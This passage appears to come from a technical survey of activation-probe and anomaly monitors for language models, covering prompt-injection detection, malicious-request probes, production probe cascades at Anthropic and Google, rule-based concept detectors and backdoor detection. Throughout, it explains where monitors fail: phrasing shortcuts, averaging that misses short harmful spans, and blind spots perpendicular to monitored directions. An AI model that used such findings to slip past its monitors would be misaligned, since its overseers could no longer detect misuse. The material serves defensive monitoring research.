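This weakens the claim that a probe has privileged access to the model's decision. Word counts predict the outcome as well as the probe does, without using the model's activations, so the probe's AUROC of 0.853 before the action doesn't show that it detects a decision the model has already made. The models in this experiment always chose the most probable next token, so the text determined the action. A classifier could therefore succeed by learning which combinations of task and attack Qwen tends to obey, and the activation probe may have learned the same thing.

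The classifiers learn more than which attack is present. When Sinha held out each of the six planted instructions in turn, the activation probe's AUROC on the held-out instruction was between 0.81 and 0.95. Knowing only which instruction was planted would give at most 0.63.

With a weaker baseline, the activation probe's AUROC of 0.795 on new user tasks would have looked like strong evidence for reading activations. Naive Bayes, a simpler text classifier, scored only 0.673.

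The activation probe did detect exposure better than the TF-IDF classifier, with an AUROC of 1.000 compared to 0.790. But when Sinha asked Qwen how likely the text was to contain an injection, its answers had an AUROC of 0.985, so the information was in the text and the word counts didn't capture it. Qwen was much worse at predicting its own compliance, with an AUROC of 0.615.

To separate a decision from a risky situation, researchers need the same situation to end in different ways. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo cases up to the moment when the agent reads the planted instructions, then ran each one several times from there. If *p*(*s*) is the share of runs from situation *s* in which the agent complies, and *ȳ* is the share over all runs, the part of the outcome that the situation fixes is:

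*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

*V* is 1 if each situation always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if every situation has the same compliance rate. For Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, *V* was 0.91. With reasoning turned on, it was 0.62, which means that much of the outcome depended on what the model wrote after reading the instructions. A monitor that reads the activations before the reasoning starts can't predict that part.

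Jia and colleagues then tested monitors by comparing complying runs only with resisting runs that began in the same situation. A monitor that responds only to the situation has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this test. During the first fifth of the reasoning, the AUROC of activation probes was between 0.07 lower and 0.03 higher than that of TF-IDF classifiers, with no clear difference in any of five settings. There was therefore no sign that the activations revealed the decision earlier than the text did.

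*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that activation probes have a small advantage over a text classifier before a model reasons and a large one afterwards. The classifier saw only the input, though, so the later advantage might come from the written reasoning, which a text monitor could also read. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites several tasks on which probes match or beat text-only monitors, but also an auditing task on which access to the model's internals didn't help. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such access helps less than researchers had hoped when the transcript already contains enough information to answer the question.

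### Malicious requests and how people phrase them

Probes for malicious requests can also learn the situation, in this case the style of the dataset that the requests came from. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmless requests and one of malicious requests. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same collections but fell sharply on others. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on the malicious collection BeaverTailsEval was 99.5% accurate on new examples from its own collections, but it detected only 29.0% of the requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, which are also malicious collections. Naive Bayes classifiers that counted short word sequences were 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections, so high scores there didn't require understanding harm.

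To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious request but keep its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should accept these rewrites as benign. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites to change their phrasing as well. The table gives results for probes trained on AdvBench:

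| Model | Accuracy on original requests | Harmless rewrites accepted, same phrasing | Harmless rewrites accepted, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged at least about three quarters of the harmless requests that were phrased like malicious ones, and far fewer after the phrasing changed. Individual words also triggered false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

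These results are good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, but Wang and colleagues did not run a control in which they paraphrased the harmful requests too. If the probes had also classified those as benign, it would mean that they classify GPT-4o's paraphrases as benign whatever the content. The low catch rates on HarmBench and AdvBench were also measured at a fixed threshold, so the probes may still score malicious requests higher than harmless ones.

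Wang and colleagues conclude that this weakness is inherent to probing, but the way they built their contrast sets could explain it more simply. They took all the malicious examples from one source and all the harmless ones from another, so any difference in style between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed one such difference before fitting and found harm directions that did carry over to other collections.

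### Asking the model to classify the request

The models themselves could recognise the malicious requests. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B directly, it correctly classified at least 99.5% of the requests in both AdvBench and HarmBench. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) try to make that judgement available to a probe. After the user's request, they add a short instruction that tells the model to begin its response by labelling the input malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the answer the user receives. Tillman and Mossing had already tested a similar method on GPT-4o.

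David and Fomin trained each probe on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one they had left out. They also tried a version of the instruction with the meaningless labels A and B. These are averages over nine datasets containing malicious requests:

| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, A or B | AUROC, malicious or benign | TPR at 1% FPR, no instruction | TPR at 1% FPR, A or B | TPR at 1% FPR, malicious or benign |
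|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 18% | 35% | 42% |

The labels hardly affect the AUROC, so the improvement doesn't come from words like "malicious" in the instruction. The labels matter more at a strict threshold, especially on Llama, where the monitor catches fewer malicious requests with the A-or-B version than with no instruction.

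On Gemma, the instruction also brought the directions for different kinds of attack closer together. It raised the average cosine between the differences of means for different malicious datasets from 0.18 to 0.90, so a single direction could cover most of them. However, unrelated text had much of the same effect on how well such directions transferred, and the directions in the other two models already transferred well without the instruction.

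The method improves detection on unfamiliar datasets, but that doesn't show that the probe has stopped relying on phrasing. David and Fomin say they don't claim the probe detects actual harmfulness. They didn't repeat the test with harmless rewrites, and their malicious and harmless requests still come largely from different datasets. They also tested only chat requests, so the method might not help with documents that an agent reads.

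### How to check what a direction measures

A classifier can predict even the label "exposed" without using the content of the planted text. Dong and colleagues took their negative examples from other moments in the same attacked runs, before or after the planted text arrived. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier on only seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text lengths. Its AUROC on this kind of test was 0.91 to 0.98, close to that of the activation probes.

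Matched pairs can remove such shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with a clean twin, which is the same moment in a run of the same task without the attack. They also made look-alikes by putting a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They then trained new probes with both kinds of example on the safe side. The table shows how often the old and new probes flagged harmless cases, as medians over six models:

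| Harmless case | Standard training | Training with matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

Neither probe was trained on harmless instructions, so the improvement on them suggests that the new direction is less sensitive to instructions in general. The new probes also used a different classifier, but that classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes when trained on the standard data.

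With the default threshold, the new probes caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting in unfamiliar applications, compared with 95% for the standard probes. The benefit of the new probes also depends on the threshold, because a strict threshold is already above most clean twins' scores. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the standard and new probes caught similar shares of successful attacks in unfamiliar applications, 80% and 82%.

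A designer can also keep the appearance of an attack and remove its meaning. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe that detected malicious banners in screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. Banners of gibberish in the same font and position gave the same result. When they compared malicious banners with gibberish ones, the AUROC was 0.489. It was 0.718 against banners with harmless commands, so the wording may have had some effect, but the test had only 20 banners of each kind.

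A text-only baseline should use the same training examples as the probe. Kale and Vishwanath's word-count filter flagged 81% of look-alikes with the standard data and 4% with the matched data, and it distinguished attacks from clean twins at least as well as the activation probe. The probe did better when they moved both monitors to new applications without resetting the threshold, catching 82% of successful attacks while the filter caught 38%.

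To evaluate commitment, a designer should compare unsafe cases separately with clean cases and with attacked-but-safe ones. For models that reason before acting, a single run isn't enough to label a case. Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same task could disagree up to 35% of the time, so some labels in a contrast set would be due to chance. Running each task several times makes the labels more reliable and lets the designer compare runs from the same situation.

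Holding out a whole family of tasks shows whether a direction depends on something peculiar to the training families. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used this kind of test on the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the most weight in a malicious-prompt classifier and found that 28% were dataset shortcuts. Some of these looked useful because they were much more active on malicious prompts, but they failed when their dataset was left out. Removing every direction that identified a dataset helped on some datasets and hurt on others, probably because those directions overlap with the ones that indicate safety.

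Testing on a held-out family can't detect a shortcut that the family shares with the training data. Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers still had an AUROC of at least 0.91 in applications absent from training, because AgentDojo's attacks arrive at predictable moments and usually lengthen the text in those applications too. The held-out family therefore needs its own clean twins and look-alikes.

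## Does reading more layers, tokens or directions work better?

Most of the probes so far summarise a text with activations from a single layer and score them along one direction. A monitor can also use more layers, more tokens, a nonlinear function, or separate detectors for several concepts. Designers often change two or three of these at once, so it isn't always clear which change improved the result.

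### Formulas for the wider probes

Let *h*ₜ be the activation at token *t* and *s*ₜ = *w·h*ₜ + *b* its linear score. Superscripts number the layers from 1 to *L*.

| What the monitor reads | Score |
|---|---|
| One token, one layer | *w·h* + *b* |
| More layers | *w*¹*·h*¹ + *w*²*·h*² + … + *w*ᴸ*·h*ᴸ + *b* |
| More tokens, averaged | Average of *s*ₜ over all tokens |
| More tokens, maximum | Highest *s*ₜ |
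| More tokens, attention | Σ αₜ(*v·h*ₜ), where αₜ = exp(*q·h*ₜ) / Σ exp(*q·h*ᵢ) |
| Nonlinear function | *a·*ReLU(*Ah* + *c*) + *b* |
| Several concepts | A rule, such as "concept 1, and either concept 2 or concept 3" |

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also uses the attention probe, in which one direction, *q*, determines how much each token counts and another, *v*, supplies the score. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and it can draw curved boundaries.

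A linear probe that reads several layers still reads a single direction. The activations from all the layers, joined end to end, form one long vector, and the probe's weights are one direction in that larger space. Averaging doesn't change this, because the average of the linear scores is the score of the average activation. Only maxima, attention, nonlinear functions and rules go beyond a single weighted sum.

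### How model size and labels affect the error

Wu and Wei measured how a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the model and the number of labels. They built six datasets on truth, sycophancy, policy violations, general harm, jailbreaks and prompt injection, each with up to a million or more labelled examples. To keep probes from relying on shortcuts in the phrasing, they used matched pairs of examples, such as a request about printing banknotes that pass as real and a harmless one about printing stage money. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, by contrast, a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00.

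Wu and Wei trained narrow and wide probes on 20 base models, using between 32 and a million labels. The narrow (last-token) probe reads one layer at one token, while the wide (all-layer) probe reads every layer at every token. They define a probe's error *E* as 1 − AUROC, so an error of 0.5 is chance.

Their first law gives the error that remains when labels are plentiful. For the all-layer probe on true and false statements, with *N* the size of a Qwen2.5 model in billions of parameters, it is:

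*E*(*N*) = 0.15 *N*⁻⁰·²²

For the largest model, which has 72.7 billion parameters, the law gives an error of 0.15 × 72.7⁻⁰·²² = 0.058. The measured error was 0.056. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2⁻⁰·²², or 0.86. The exponent differs between tasks and model families, so a designer has to refit it for each.

The second law describes how the error falls from chance towards this floor as the number of labels *D* grows:

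*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

*B* is 3,400 for the same probe and task. The last fraction is the share of the gap between chance and the floor that remains. It is 1 with no labels and 0.11 for the 7.6-billion-parameter model with 10,000 labels. The floor is 0.096, so the predicted error is 0.14, slightly below the measured error of between 0.15 and 0.20. The law is typically off by 0.03.

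The last-token probe follows the same size law with different constants. Its label law needs one more constant because its error falls more gradually. It also needs far fewer labels to get near its error floor. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it got halfway to its floor with about 100 labels, while the all-layer probe needed about 2,100.

The all-layer probe therefore needs many labels to do better. With 32 labels on the largest Qwen2.5 model, its AUROC was 0.28 lower. It first scored higher at about 10,000 labels on the three largest models and about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 higher on the smallest model but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. So reading everything brought little benefit on large models, at least for short factual statements, where the last token can summarise the whole text.

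A designer can use the laws to choose a probe before collecting labels for a larger model. Wu and Wei used the smaller Qwen2.5 models to predict that the two probes would perform equally well on the 32-billion-parameter model at 9,300 labels, and the measured figure was 9,100. Across 200 random combinations of task, model and label count, using the laws to choose gave the better probe, or one almost as good, 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always choosing the all-layer probe.

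### Changing one thing at a time

The two probes also differ in how they combine tokens and how they are trained, so Wu and Wei varied some of the choices separately on the same true and false statements.

The best single layer was always 64% to 80% of the way through the model, and using it instead of the last layer lowered the error by 0.018 to 0.085.

Reading more tokens helped once there were enough labels. With 100 labels, using the last token alone worked better than using learned weights over the last 64 tokens. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights lowered the error by 0.025 to 0.046. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they began to outperform the last token at 1,000 labels, far fewer than the all-layer probe needed. The extra layers may therefore be much of the reason the all-layer probe needs so many labels, although the two experiments used different training methods and test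 sets.

Replacing the linear score with an MLP didn't improve AUROC, even with a million labels; the average change across 13 models was −0.001. Projecting the activation onto a 16-dimensional subspace before applying a linear score also made little difference, as expected, because the two steps together are still a linear score along one direction.

Results on other tasks are less consistent. For prompt-injection exposure, Dong and colleagues found that a linear probe on one layer had a mean AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.956 for a probe on three adjacent layers, and that MLPs did worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), linear probes on all layers did about as well as those on one good layer, while an MLP did worse on all layers than on one. But in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*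 (2026), an MLP on all layers was usually best at identifying the important steps in a model's reasoning. Small transformers that read every token and layer separately did worse and took much more compute to train.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) provides the clearest case for reading more tokens. It tests how well probes predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe was 88% accurate, while a linear probe was only 32% accurate. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, so the attention probe's extra flexibility alone doesn't explain its higher accuracy. The activations contained information about the coming answer that the linear probe couldn't extract.

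### Anthropic's probe reads every layer along one direction

The all-layer probe that Wu and Wei tested comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who designed it to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works as follows:

1. At each token, the probe joins the activations from all layers and computes a linear score.
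2. During training, it averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens. A single token with a score of 16 among fifteen zeros then gives an average of only 1, so an isolated spike is less likely to raise an alarm.
3. Training gives each position *t* a weight proportional to exp(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ is the averaged score, so the highest-scoring positions count most.
4. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average, because it needs only one stored number.

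Step 3 deals with a problem caused by labelling whole conversations. If a conversation begins harmlessly and turns harmful later, ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless part a low score. If three positions have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, their weights are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the beginning as safe. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the highest score, which is most likely to cause a false alarm.

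Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by human red-teamers to get dangerous information from Claude Sonnet 4. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. Removing either the smoothing or the weighted training also made the probe worse. The full probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

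This is the strongest evidence for reading many layers, but it doesn't show that a monitor needs many directions. The probe computes a single weighted sum per token, which would combine 188,416 numbers on a model with 46 layers of 4,096 entries each. The extra layers may help simply by averaging out noise. If four layers held the same signal with independent noise, adding their scores would double the gap between the classes, measured in standard deviations. The real gain is probably smaller, because each layer passes most of its activation on to the next, so the layers share noise.

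### Sending suspicious cases to a second monitor

Anthropic's full system is a cascade. The probe scores every conversation, and if its score exceeds a threshold, the fine-tuned Haiku classifier, which takes more compute, scores the conversation too. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in a "shadow" test. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms therefore led to a refusal. The table compares this system with three earlier ones:

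| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

This system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier that reads everything. Using two classifiers in sequence, along with newer models and more efficient software, had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and replacing the smaller classifier with a probe cut it by a further factor of about 8. The system's 0.05% refusal rate is low, though not the lowest in the table. Red-teamers found it the hardest of the four systems to break.

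The probe and the classifier also complement each other. Their scores on red-teaming attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. However, the second monitor runs only on conversations that the probe flags, so it can't catch an attack that the probe misses.

### Long inputs defeat averages

A probe that averages over tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose a thousand tokens in a million-token prompt are harmful and score 5, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.994, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. The maximum is 5, so a probe that uses the maximum score can easily detect the passage.

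But taking the maximum score amounts to checking every token separately, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the prompt, just as it grows when a monitor checks an agent repeatedly. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and token scores are independent, a harmless prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance of triggering the monitor.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this trade-off in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed in or around large amounts of code.

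One design, MultiMax, scores each token in several ways, takes the highest value for each, and adds these up. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise between an average and a maximum. It passes each activation through an MLP, computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and takes the highest:

score = max over *t* of (Σ αⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ αⱼ), summing over tokens *j* from *t* − 9 to *t*

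Here *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j* and αⱼ is its attention weight. The weighting keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting the score of a harmful passage, and one odd token affects the result less than it would if the monitor took the maximum token score.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
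| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Reading more tokens helps only if the monitor combines them well. Averaging across tokens missed nearly every long attack, while taking the maximum raised many false alarms, even though both methods read the same activations. The selected probe comes close to a full language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, as measured by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but increased the computation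 needed for training 22-fold.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. A request that is harmful only when combined with earlier messages may not produce any ten-token run with a high score.

These results don't show whether Google's or Anthropic's design is better. The moving-average probe in the table resembles Anthropic's, but it reads one layer, uses much lighter smoothing and learned its weights from plain averages. Kramár and colleagues didn't test probes that read every layer.

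They did test a cascade, which works differently from Anthropic's. The probe accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes those in between to a language model, which decides. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either monitor alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products.

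### Giving the probe a memory

By late 2026, several developers had published probes that go beyond a linear score. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, list a design from OpenAI that passes each activation through an MLP and then uses attention, with less weight on older tokens. Their own probe, built at Reflection AI for its model Beam, has a memory that it updates at every token:

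*u*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*u*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*c*ₜ

The memory *u*ₜ is a list of numbers. The probe computes new content *c*ₜ from the current activation, along with a gate *g*ₜ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory to replace. The score is a weighted sum of the memory's entries. Unlike a ten-token average, the memory can keep information from an earlier message, and the amount of computation per token doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer.

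Alfano and colleagues trained this probe on more than a million labelled chunks of agent conversations, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. This comparison favours the probe because the same automated process labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe could learn that process's labelling patterns. Kimi K3 also had only a written policy and one call per chunk, while the labelling process used several language-model calls per chunk.

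The memory mainly helped the probe locate harm within a conversation. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the probe did about as well as an MLP with no memory, but with more data it became better at identifying which chunks were harmful. It was about as good as the other leading probes at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. On isolated cybersecurity requests, it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, while an attention probe caught 81.1% with slightly more false alarms. Alfano and colleagues didn't test a linear probe here, so the results don't show how much the nonlinear part adds.

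They also measured how much a probe slows a running service. When the probe shared hardware with the model and 64 people were using it, the service produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate processor cut the drop in tokens per second to 0.6%. The probe needs little computation, but the service has to hold back each token until the probe has scored it.

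### Combining several concepts with rules

The monitors described so far each give a single score for "harmful". *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead detects 23 narrower concepts and combines them with rules. The concepts include making a threat, building trust, creating content and discussing taxation. The rule for tax scams, for example, requires both a threat and taxation. The rule for phishing requires the model to be creating content that tells someone to click a link, tells them to provide something, or concerns personal information.

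To train the detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues collected 300 short texts for each concept. They asked the model to think about the concept while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small recurrent network to estimate, for each token, the probability that each concept is present. The network takes attention outputs from a range of layers as input, so GAVEL is wider than a simple probe in all four ways. Each training text illustrated only one concept, but the detector also recognised several at once in real conversations.

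Rules can express distinctions that a weighted sum cannot. The rule for romance scams requires three things: emotional engagement, a demand such as "buy" or "click", and either trust-building or pretending to be human. Suppose all of the following conversations include emotional engagement:

| Other concepts present | Alarm? |
|---|---|
| "Buy" and trust-building | Yes |
| "Click" and pretending to be human | Yes |
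| "Buy" and "click" | No |
| Trust-building and pretending to be human | No |

Together, the top two conversations contain exactly the same concepts as the bottom two. For any fixed concept weights, the two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the top two can't both be above a threshold while the bottom two are both below it. In this case, a monitor does need several separate scores at runtime.

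On nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 on Mistral-7B and flagged almost none of the harmless conversations on similar topics. A classifier trained directly on examples of each kind of misuse had an average AUROC of 0.97 and flagged 7% of the harmless conversations, including 35% of those related to phishing. Trained on English texts, GAVEL also caught 86% to 98% of violations in Spanish and Mandarin in the four categories tested. It added less than 1% to the model's time per token.

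GAVEL performed worse on ordinary conversations, flagging 0.8% of one collection and 8.8% of another, which is far too many for a large service. One possible reason is that any of the nine rules can raise an alarm on these conversations. Another is that Rozenfeld and colleagues usually counted a concept as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation, so two unrelated passages could together satisfy a rule. The test conversations were also artificial, because GPT-4.1 wrote them, as well as the texts used to train the detector.

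The rules can be too broad. The one for election propaganda requires only content creation and electoral politics, so a harmless school essay about voting would also match it. Such mistakes are easier to find than in an ordinary probe, because each alarm lists the concepts and tokens that triggered it. The designer can then change the rule without retraining anything, if the detector already covers the concepts needed. But unlike an anomaly monitor, a rule requires somebody to describe the danger in advance.

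## What does a narrow monitor fail to see?

A narrow monitor's score depends only on *Ph*, the projection of the activation *h* onto the separating subspace. If a vector *z* is perpendicular to that subspace, *Pz* = 0, so:

*P*(*h* + *z*) = *Ph*

Adding *z* to the activation doesn't change the score, however long *z* is. A nonlinear score doesn't change either, because its input stays the same.

The monitor may therefore miss a danger outside the contrast set. Such a danger could still move activations along the monitored directions by chance, but the movement would usually be small. In Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, a shift of length 5 in a random direction typically changes the score along a given direction by about 5/√4,096, or 0.08. New dangers probably don't shift activations in random directions, though. The probes that Shah and colleagues trained for 55 kinds of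 harm were nearly identical, which suggests that a new kind of openly harmful request would often score high too. The problem matters most for dangers that don't resemble anything in the contrast set.

McKenzie and colleagues, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), warn that designers have to choose in advance which concepts to monitor and risk a blind spot if they overlook one. Alfano and colleagues write that extending their cyber-misuse probe to other harms, such as help with biological weapons, will require new training data, policies and evaluations for each one.

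### Measuring distance from normal

An anomaly monitor avoids this problem, because its designer fits it only to normal activations. A common measure of how far an activation lies from normal is the Mahalanobis distance:

*D*(*h*) = √((*h* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ))

Here μ is the average normal activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of normal activations. If the entries vary independently, *D*² is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose activations have two entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and a new activation is 5 above average on the first and 0.5 above average on the second. The entries are then 0.5 and 5 standard deviations above average, so *D*² is 0.5² + 5² = 25.25. Nearly all of it comes from the second entry, even though that entry moved less, because it normally varies so little.

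Fisher's discriminant uses a covariance matrix in the same way, but it also needs the average unsafe activation to set the single direction it measures. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures unusual movement in every direction.

### A known shift and an unknown one in 4,096 dimensions

A monitor that covers every direction is less sensitive to a shift along any one of them. Suppose ordinary activations have 4,096 independent entries, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a known danger shifts the activations by 5 along a direction *u*.

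Normal scores exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time and unsafe scores average 5, so a monitor that reads only *u* catches 99.6% of unsafe cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

For normal activations, *D*² averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. The threshold for 1% false alarms is about 2.33 standard deviations above the average, at 4,307. The shift of 5 adds only 25 to the average, so unsafe cases average 4,121 and the monitor catches about 2% of them.

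If the danger instead shifts activations perpendicular to *u*, the narrow monitor flags unsafe cases only as often as safe ones. The anomaly monitor still catches 2% of the unsafe cases, because *D*² doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. To catch half of them, the average *D*² has to reach the threshold, which requires a squared shift of about 211, or a shift of about 14.5.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Catch rate of the score along *u* | Catch rate of *D*² |
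|---|---|---|
| 5 along *u* | 99.6% | 2% |
| 5 perpendicular to *u* | 1% | 2% |
| 14.5 perpendicular to *u* | 1% | 50% |

In this example, running both monitors would weaken detection very little. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the narrow monitor would still catch 99% of the known shifts, and unknown shifts would have to measure 15.3 instead of 14.5 for the anomaly monitor to catch half of them.

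### Where real activations break the assumptions

Real activations don't vary equally in every direction. Reblitz-Richardson found only 9 to 15 effective dimensions just before the answer, so activations vary very little along most directions. This can help an anomaly monitor, because a shift of 1.45 along a direction with a normal standard deviation of 0.1 counts as 14.5 standard deviations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) found the clearest signs of misbehaviour in the entries that varied least on clean inputs.

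The entries aren't independent either, and estimating their correlations takes a lot of data. The covariance matrix for 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million different numbers. Min and colleagues had 200 clean examples, so for each layer they estimated only the variance of each entry. A monitor built this way can miss an unusual combination of values if each value is normal by itself.

Normal activations also form more than one cluster. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, sorted safe responses from Llama-3-8B into clusters and measured each response's distance from the centre of its cluster. They then set one threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses overall. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe responses, 71 had none flagged and 7 had more than half flagged. An unsafe response in one of the 71 clusters would have to be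 further from the centre than every safe response there to be flagged.

The example also assumes that normal traffic stays the same. A monitor that detects anything unfamiliar will also flag harmless responses from new domains. When Chen and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 5% of familiar safe responses, the same method flagged 12% to 92% of responses in two harmless collections from new domains, depending on the model.

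### Anomaly monitors on language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether an anomaly monitor can detect a change in how a model answers without having seen an example of it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of several "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. They fitted the monitors only to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with both kinds of name, none of which the monitors had seen.

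The Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but performance varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best monitors were often perfect. On sentiment classification, the monitors Johnston and colleagues tried averaged an AUROC of 0.488 on Mistral and 0.528 on Llama, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

Success depended largely on how far apart the two groups of activations were, which Johnston and colleagues measured by dividing the squared distance between the groups' averages by the total variance. No monitor did well when this ratio was below 1%, and few did badly when it was above 10%. In the 4,096-dimension example, the ratio is 0.6% for the shift of 5 and about 5% for the shift of 14.5, so the example gives a realistic idea of how large an unknown shift has to be for a monitor to detect it.

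It is less clear what the monitors detected. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the two characters would give the same answer and 0.790 where they would differ, so it can't have been responding only to wrong answers. It may have detected the use of the faulty rule, or only the kind of name in the prompt. Most tasks were easier in an earlier version of the test that used a single name for each character, probably because the monitors could recognise the name.

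Min and colleagues built a monitor that reads every layer. At the last token of the prompt, it measures how far the change in activation from each layer to the next is from normal, then combines these distances into one score. They tested it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains a model to show when the prompt contains a trigger. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the monitor missed fewer than 1% of triggered prompts on average. But it also flagged about 15% of clean prompts, so these results don't show how many triggered prompts it would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

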